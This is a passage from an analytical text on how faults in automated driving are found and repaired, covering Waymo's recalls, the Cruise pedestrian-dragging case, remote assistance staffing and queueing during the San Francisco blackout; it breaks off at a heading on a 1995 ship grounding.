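Supervisors may catch a smaller share of mistakes as a machine improves, so even a high success rate does not settle whether supervision makes a system safe. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and its driver, kept alert by the frequent errors, catches 99.9% of them, so that one gets through every million kilometres. If better software makes a mistake only every 10,000 km, but the driver relaxes and catches 98%, one gets through every 500,000 km and the car crashes twice as often. In this invented example, the better software would make the car safer if the driver still caught more than 99% of mistakes. To know which case applies, a company has to count successful interventions as well as crashes, and separate the necessary interventions from those where the driver was merely nervous.

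Rescues can also go unrecorded for simpler reasons. After the first Lion Air crew landed in Jakarta, the captain reported the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the shaking column, the runaway stabiliser or the cut-out switches, which the crew had returned to normal. The engineer cleaned out the air-pressure lines, tested the system and released the aircraft. The airline's duty manager took the captain's report for an everyday technical problem, and the aircraft left again before the safety department opened in the morning.

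## How are faulty instructions found and repaired in driverless cars?

A driverless taxi records its journeys in detail, whereas the engineer who released the Lion Air aircraft in Jakarta had only the captain's incomplete report. The company that writes the taxi's software often owns the car too. Its engineers can search thousands of journeys for the same mistake and change the instructions in every car within days. But nobody sits at the controls to catch a mistake as it happens, and every car with the same software may repeat it until the engineers finish the repair.

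Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market for driverless taxis. It filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, none of them for a broken part. These recalls show how faulty instructions are repaired and how the repairs can fall short.

### From an event on the road to a recall

A repair starts when somebody notices an event. The company may find it through monitoring, and police officers, passengers and bystanders with cameras often see it too. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews events from the road and can restrict where the cars drive or order an urgent software change. A separate Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall.

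The quickest remedy is usually to restrict the operational design domain (ODD) so that the cars no longer meet the situation they handle badly, since this can be done before new driving software is ready. Engineers then look for the cause, write and test a correction, and send it to the cars in stages.

In American law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal report of a safety defect to NHTSA, together with a remedy. Owners of ordinary cars often have to visit a dealer for the repair. Waymo owns all its cars and updates them remotely, so it may have finished the repair before it files the recall. Someone still has to check afterward whether the fault returns.

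### Leaving a stop for a school bus

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars had instructions to do so, but they also had an older instruction to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The two conflict only if the software calculates that a car waiting for a bus is impeding it.

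Waymo explained in its recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached the fleet widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

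Nobody had changed the instruction about priority vehicles, so an engineer who reread it would have found nothing new. The new predictions may well have improved the driving elsewhere, but combining them with the old instruction caused the fault. If the software had ranked staying stopped for a school bus above making way for one, as a rulebook can, the car would have stayed stopped whatever the software predicted.

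Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm retracted. Engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often, and in October they traced the cause. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo sent corrected software to its cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, dated 25 September to 14 November, and to no collisions. On 2 December the Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 cars, all of which already had the corrected software.

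Outsiders had also found the problem. In September an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car approached from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down its whole left side. This incident has the same date as the one in Waymo's chronology, 22 September, but the two may not be the same. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

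In Austin, Texas, the school district wrote to Waymo on 20 November about 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo not to drive from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson cited in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo had finished its update by then, and its chief safety officer told KSAT that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

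Waymo's explanation may not cover every case. The company told NHTSA that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but Atlanta's schools had counted six violations since May, as reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If some of those violations happened before August, something else caused them, and correcting the August fault may not have removed that cause.

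### Did the update work?

By 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update, the Austin district had reported a 20th violation. Waymo tested its software on the district's buses that month. The total had reached 24 by 20 January 2026, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, then drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that this was not a school bus with active signals. The November correction dealt with cars that moved off to avoid impeding a bus, so it could hardly have prevented this case, although the school district saw both faults as the same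 violation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It said most of the incidents identified in its investigation had occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the update. The query covers 2,895 cars. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

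Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is confidential. By January, the Austin and Atlanta districts had together reported 30 violations, only about five of them after the update. Since NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the update, its total is probably much larger than the public counts.

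Even if most of the violations came after the update, that does not prove the update failed. Cars drove with the August fault for about nine weeks before Waymo finished correcting it, and about 36 weeks of school passed between the correction and the opening of the query. If NHTSA's count covers all of those weeks, the two periods would contain about the same number of violations even if the update had cut the weekly rate of violations by three-quarters. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025 it asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had had (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025)). Citations are a poor substitute, because a car receives one only if a camera or a person records the violation and somebody follows it up.

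### Kinds of fault

Waymo's four later recalls involve other mistakes. Sorting all five by what went wrong gives an idea of what each repair required.

| Recall | Cars | What happened | Kind of fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, school buses | 3,067 | Cars left a stop to avoid impeding a bus | Wrong priority | Software, complete 56 days after the first known event |
| 26E026, flooded roads | 3,791 | A car detected deep water, slowed down and kept going | Missing case | Restrictions the same day, with the final remedy still in development when Waymo filed |
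| 26E035, construction zones | 3,871 | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs and between cones | Wrong priority, failed recognition or both | Restrictions, then software, complete 79 days after the first event listed |
| 26E086, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Cars entered lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles | Mainly failed recognition | No freeway rides while Waymo develops a remedy |
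| 26E087, officers directing traffic | 4,488 | A car moved off after losing sight of the officer who had stopped it | Lost memory of a command | Software, complete 182 days after the crash |

The flood recall began on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car continued at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle, but the cars had no suitable instruction for water they could not cross on faster roads. Stopping is the obvious correction, though it is also dangerous on a fast road in heavy rain. Stopped cars can cause problems in town too, as Waymo found when its cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco.

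Waymo restricted the cars the same day by adding weather-related limits and changing their maps. It had no final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing one. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the company also paused service in Georgia and Texas during May because cars were entering flooded streets. Restrictions based on maps and weather can only keep cars away from floods that someone has anticipated.

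Failures in construction zones were harder to diagnose. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. A passenger in one Waymo car that month told CBS News that the car sped up among the construction signs, with police in pursuit, before leaving the freeway. Passengers may be the first to notice a problem, but they cannot steer the car.

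Waymo said its software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Engineers can fix the first problem by changing how the software ranks hazards, but that won't help if the software doesn't recognise the zone, because its instructions about construction zones then never apply. Waymo worked on both problems. It also programmed the cars to slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, so that they drive more safely while detection is uncertain. Staff would do more to keep cars out of planned construction zones, and remote assistants would be able to do more if a car entered one.

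In the recall about officers, the software had interpreted the instruction correctly. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the filing, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo found that its software did not fully retain an officer's command while the officer was out of sight. Waymo knew of no other collision with this cause.

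A human driver would hardly notice the difference between "stay while the officer is signalling stop" and "stay until the officer signals go". In the temporal logic described earlier, where □ means "always", they are separate rules:

□(stop signal in view → stay)

□(stop signal given → (stay until go signal))

Waymo has not published its own wording, but the first rule would produce this crash. The second would prevent it, but if the officer left without waving the car on, the car would never move again. An engineer therefore has to add other ways for the command to end, such as the traffic lights coming back on or a remote assistant confirming that the officer has gone. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* adds further cases. The person waving a car through a red light might not be a police officer, or an officer might send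 a car towards a freeway it is not allowed to use.

### California closes its freeways to Waymo

The construction-zone repair went through every stage of the cycle, but the problem came back. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, began returning to the freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Citing the new recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November.

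On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder of a San Francisco freeway to try to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example so that workers can clear debris. Hogan recalls encountering a traffic break as a newcomer to California and not knowing what it was, but slowing down because the officers plainly wanted drivers to stay behind them.

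A traffic break needs no sign, cone or barrier, so a closed-lane rule that depends on them would miss it. Engineers can add a rule for traffic breaks now that they know about this one. Hogan expects progress to come this way, recall by recall, and sees driving as a social activity in which people constantly improvise. This approach can work as long as the first encounter with each new situation does little damage.

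Waymo tightened its freeway limits on 6 November. Three more cars entered a work area marked by cones on 9 November, and the company added more limits over the next two days. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into construction zones where people were working. It told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the incidents in May. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

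The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company continued testing with trained staff behind the wheel. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one over how its cars handle closed lanes and the other over how they respond to officers directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* quotes Waymo as saying the closed-lane recall is meant "to strengthen how the Waymo Driver navigates closed freeway lanes". Waymo was still working on the software for that recall, but had finished the software for the other on 6 November.

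Waymo's spring filing lists 13 entries over 38 days, and its autumn filing lists 11 over 40 days, which fits poorly with the company's description of the freeway episodes as largely isolated. The comparison is rough because the fleet and its mileage changed, and Waymo may not have counted the same things in both filings. The 13 spring entries also happened on only three dates, so one badly handled closure can add five or seven to the total. The June update may have prevented many entries that can't be counted. It still left people working on a freeway exposed to a hazard that Waymo had reported as repaired, and a regulator could reasonably ask for proof of the repair before the cars returned.

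### Cruise's pull-over

Instructions for what to do after a crash are hard to get right because crashes are rare and varied. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over out of traffic. It did so with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

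The car should have stayed where it was. Pulling over after a minor bump is good practice and often a legal duty, but the instruction to do so was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software moved the car without establishing that. The software failed to recognise the situation, and its instructions did not cover it. Better detection would have helped, but so would an instruction to stay still whenever a pedestrian might be trapped.

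California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing is unlikely to reveal a fault that rare before it occurs in public use.

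Cruise's first accounts to regulators left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later admitted submitting a false report. Repair depends heavily on the operator at this stage because the operator holds the recordings. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, so the corrected instruction never had a long trial on the road.

### Fewer crashes, repeated mistakes

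According to Waymo's latest figures, as given by Potter, its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. In December 2025 the company's figure was 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and NPR noted that two independent analyses supported its claim to be safer than human drivers.

Total crashes can rise as a fleet grows, even if its cars are improving. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, while the number of crashes per million miles has been falling. If a fleet drives four times as far and has three times as many crashes, its crash rate has dropped by a quarter.

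These figures are consistent with the recalls. Many human crashes come from drink, tiredness, speeding and inattention, most of which a computer avoids in ordinary driving. Faulty instructions matter in a small number of unusual situations, and most of the resulting mistakes don't lead to a crash. Crash statistics leave out all 12 school-bus citations and all 11 autumn lane entries because none involved a collision.

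The situations are also rare enough to have little effect on an average. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles during the seven weeks of those 12 citations, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. If one of the violations had ended in a serious crash, perhaps killing a child because of a known fault, Waymo's five serious crashes in the example above would have become six. Its advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from 95% to 94%.

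The absence of collisions is only weak evidence of safety. If each entry into a closed lane has a probability p of causing a collision, the chance of 11 entries without one is (1 − p)¹¹, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.24. The record is therefore compatible with any risk from zero to nearly one in four per entry. The calculation assumes that the entries are independent, but those made by cars following one another into the same work zone are not, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

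Shared software also makes mistakes less independent, because many cars can make the same one, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones has little effect on how other drivers read it. Seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on a single day. An average also describes past software and roads, and a new release can change the fleet's behaviour within weeks, as the August 2025 release did.

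Human drivers also do badly around school buses. On 12 January in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. If Waymo had accepted the district's request to stop driving for eight hours a day, some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often. This added risk counts against taking a whole fleet off the road for one fault. It is a much weaker argument against narrow restrictions, such as keeping the cars away from particular bus routes when children are getting on and off.

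## What happens when a driverless car asks a remote person for help?

Waymo took eight weeks to correct its school-bus software, but a car facing an odd arrangement of cones needs an answer in seconds. Companies therefore employ remote assistants, who can supply a fact or permission that the car's instructions lack. An assistant's answer can be as imprecise or incomplete as the instructions it supplements.

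Much of what the public knows about this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 his office sent questions to Waymo, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Aurora runs driverless lorries, and the others work mainly on passenger vehicles.

### From the question to the answer

The vehicle's software usually makes the request, when it encounters something it can't interpret or that its instructions don't cover. Aurora (2026) gives the example of an unusual road closure. According to Waymo's reply to the senator, its cars also send requests as an extra check when the software could confidently proceed. Each Waymo request goes to an available agent certified for that kind of task, who answers it and returns to a common pool. The agents do not watch particular cars for trouble.

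Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras, which the agent can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. Zoox's staff can also see what the software plans to do next. Remote agents can therefore see more of what the automation is doing than many pilots can, but they join without any sense of the journey so far. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in early to learn what their process was doing, a remote agent has only a few seconds to catch up.

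The car's software may send a remote agent a multiple-choice question, as the Phoenix television station ABC15 describes, or ask which lane a row of cones is meant to close. The agent can also mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane, or draw a path for it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car had to make way for a truck on a narrow, blocked street, and the agent guided the car through a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid. Agents at May Mobility likewise approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. In such cases the agent makes an exception to a rule whose writers had not foreseen the situation.

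The software then decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If the software and the agent can't find a way forward, the company sends somebody to drive the car away. One frequent passenger told ABC15 about a car that couldn't complete a right turn because of cones and got stuck in fast traffic, and compared the exchange to "humans fighting with robot".

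Agents also help after crashes. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, it stopped in its lane. An agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. This gave a person a chance to look at the scene before the car moved, which nobody had when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it. However, Waymo told the senator that it designed its software to pull over after a collision even without an agent's confirmation.

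### Advice and remote driving

All seven companies use remote assistance, but only Tesla told the senator that its staff may also drive a car remotely. They can take over only after trying everything else and when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but says it has used the tool only in training.

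The table combines the companies' replies with delay figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delay is the time information takes to travel one way between vehicle and agent, in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | Can staff move the vehicle directly? | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
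| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Only by prompting it forward at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 ms |

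If the video reaches a remote driver 300 ms late, a car going 40 mph is already 5.4 m, more than a car's length, past where the driver sees it. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the gap is only 1.3 m. Markey's office cites an experiment by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) as evidence that a delay of this size can make remote driving dangerous.

The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard establishes what delay would make remote *assistance* dangerous, but it argues that the longer delay for Waymo's staff in the Philippines shows the risk of placing them overseas. This argument is weak for a car that has stopped and is waiting for an answer. Waymo says its agents respond within seconds, so an extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference, and the scene is more likely to change while the agent is thinking than during that extra delay.

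### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo had finished updating its school-bus software, an empty Waymo car was travelling east on a street in Austin. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The NTSB reconstructed what followed, partly from video:

- The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
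- Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
- The Waymo software sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
- Another car passed the bus.
- The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
- The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

The car was right to stop and would have obeyed the law by staying where it was. Its request for help led to the violation.

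The question was an imprecise instruction to the agent. It combined two conditions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It did not mention the stop arms, children, or the decision that depended on the answer, which was whether the car could go. The agent could therefore treat it as a picture-labelling task, whereas "May the car pass this bus?" would have given them a reason to look for children. The NTSB has not published what else was on the agent's screen or why the agent answered as they did.

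All seven companies told the senator that their software would not act on dangerous advice, and Markey's office cites this incident as a reason to doubt them. The companies' examples suggest that the safeguard covers less than they promised. Motional's software will refuse a suggested path with an object in it, and Waymo's car waited for a cyclist. In Austin, the agent answered that the bus's signals were not active, and checking for obstacles would not show whether that was true. If the lane ahead was clear, the signals were the only reason to wait, and the software had accepted the agent's answer. Waymo has not publicly explained the decision, so this is an inference.

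The software may well have been right to trust the agent more than its own reading, and still wrong to drive on. Suppose it had put the probability of active signals at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083

or about one in twelve. That is a large fall from 90%, but few people would drive past a bus at those odds when waiting costs a minute. These figures are invented. They show that the software needs a separate rule for how sure it must be before it moves, and that one answer from a reliable person may not be enough to satisfy it.

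Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation. Waymo requires its agents to hold licences, and this one worked in Michigan, where the usual delay is about 150 ms. The stop arms were out from before the question until after the answer. The agent may have misread the picture or the question.

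By September 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. It was also examining other incidents in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another, on 25 March. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He thinks the most useful part will be recommendations that other companies can apply too.

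In a public case before the one in Austin, a Waymo car ran a red light in 2024 and the company blamed an incorrect prompt from a remote assistant, as Hawkins (2026) recalls in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*. These two known cases give little indication of how often agents are wrong, because the companies do not publish error rates.

### The San Francisco blackout

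Three weeks before an agent in Austin gave a wrong answer, cars in San Francisco had to wait too long for answers. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars had a suitable instruction, to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the software sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited for a reply.

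Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The company detected some dark traffic signals from noon but had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

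According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars had by then hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. At a hearing with city officials in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to the emergency crews' phone line.

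According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The SFCTA reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The remainder is consistent with the SFCTA's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

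Waiting for confirmation is a sensible instruction when one traffic light fails. It depends on an agent soon being free, which is one of the assumptions about the world, K. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. In a large blackout, hundreds of cars asked for help at once.

Aurora says it requires its lorries to remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. A car at a crowded junction has fewer places to go, and stopping there is hardly a safe default. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, its system arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4, since a Level 4 system is supposed to reach a safe condition without help.

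### Seventy agents and a queue

Waymo has not published the length of the backlog, but one can form quickly. Suppose 70 agents are on duty, the worldwide number that Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gave two months later, and each request takes 30 seconds. The agents can clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 600/140 minutes, or about 4 minutes 17 seconds. If arrivals then fall to 100 a minute, the agents still need another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

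A shared pool gives little warning before this happens. If requests arrive at random and take 30 seconds on average, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about one second at 126 requests a minute and about five seconds at 133. Above 140, the queue grows for as long as that rate lasts. This may be why Waymo saw no notable trouble for most of the afternoon and then had to suspend the service within an hour.

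At 140 a minute, the agents could have confirmed all 7,000 crossings at dark signals in 50 minutes, so that total does not explain the backlog. The requests may have come in a short burst or taken much longer than 30 seconds each. Perhaps only some of the agents held the right certificate, and they also had to help cars in other cities.

A waiting car sends no new requests about the same junction, which slows the growth of the queue, but it may block other cars, which then need help too. Smith noticed in pictures from the blackout that some Waymo cars were blocking others. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that can't move until somebody frees the one in front. Smith, who has no inside knowledge of Waymo, suspects that companies in general have poor systems for sorting requests when there are more than their staff can handle.

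The same arithmetic gives a rough answer to how many cars one agent can look after:

N = 3600u / (rs)

Here r is the number of requests each car sends per hour, s is the number of seconds an agent spends on each, and u is the share of the agent's time that the company is willing to fill. If u is 0.8 and s is 30 seconds, an agent can handle 96 cars that each ask once an hour. If each car asks every four minutes, as it might when most of the traffic lights on its route are dark, an agent can handle only about six. Waymo had about 3,000 cars and 70 agents on duty in February 2026, or 43 cars for each agent, though not all the cars would have been on the road at once. In this example, an agent could easily handle 43 cars on an ordinary day, but not in a blackout.

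The formula counts only an agent's time. It assumes that an agent attends to the hundredth scene of a shift as well as the first, and that an agent moving from a blocked lane in Phoenix to a school bus in Austin understands both equally well. None of the companies gave the senator measurements that would test these assumptions.

To avoid a backlog of requests, a company can hire more agents, reduce the number of requests or run fewer cars. Waymo has mainly described ways to reduce requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer cars available when necessary. Doing so prevents a backlog if the company acts early enough, but cars already on the road in a sudden blackout still have to get out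 of the way.

Emergencies remain a problem for Waymo. In March 2026, one of its cars blocked an ambulance while picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). In July, Bay Area congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill for national standards to keep driverless cars from getting in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). By then, traffic jams on 4 July had added to San Francisco's complaints about Waymo, according to DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026).

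### What the companies would not tell the senator

Markey's inquiry found that companies differ widely in who does this work and under what conditions. Waymo is the only company in the inquiry that uses overseas staff, and about half of its agents are in the Philippines. These agents hold Philippine driving licences, and Waymo says it trains them in local American road rules, tests their English and retrains them every six months. It reserves the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and the police, for a team in the United States. The other companies require a US licence, although Motional makes an exception for a few staff who can't get one because of a disability.

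Markey's office considers a US licence a basic requirement for anyone who influences a car on American roads. A licence shows that someone has passed a test on the rules, and the right answer can depend on knowing a rule, such as the one on school buses. But the job mostly requires understanding an unfamiliar scene on a screen within seconds, a skill that a licence does not demonstrate.

Working hours vary too. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the system passes their work to others. Waymo judges agents on correctness and speed, and suspends an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake until the agent has retrained. Answering quickly keeps the queue short, but an agent under pressure to do so has less time to notice that a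 question is badly posed.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles need help. May Mobility said that its figures would not be comparable with other companies' and could mislead. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material", since its software resolves most of them unaided, and said that disclosure would help competitors. It added that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, because its software has become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. These percentages do not show whether its vehicles ask for help less often overall.

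Waymo's objection to the raw count is reasonable, because a request that the software withdraws two seconds later is little evidence of how much the car depends on people. But the senator had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo declined to give that figure too. According to the SFCTA, Waymo would not say at the hearing on the blackout how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

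Waymo points to a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance centres and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed an industry consortium's guidance. Koopman objects that no independent body continually checks whether daily practice matches the company's claims. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), Koopman argues that the car and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together.

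In March 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance, and his office announced that he was preparing a bill to set staff standards and require reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Without such reporting, outsiders can set only a very loose upper limit on how often cars get help. At 30 seconds a request, 70 agents working around the clock could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles in that time, so they could be getting human help as often as every 2.8 miles. They probably get it much less often, but outsiders can't rule out that rate from the staffing numbers alone.

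## How does the problem arise at sea?

A ship can follow a poor instruction for more than a day before anyone notices, whereas a driverless taxi's mistakes usually become apparent within seconds. Ships move slowly and run for long periods with nothing to correct. Far from land, an officer can see little to check the instruments against, and nobody on board can feel a sideways drift of half a knot. The rules for avoiding other ships add another difficulty because they expressly call for judgement.

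Ships move slowly, so their crews have more time to respond than the pilots over Strasbourg or the driver in Tempe had. This should help, but not much if the crew sees no sign of trouble or mistakes a poor instruction for a broken machine.

### Royal Majesty, 1995

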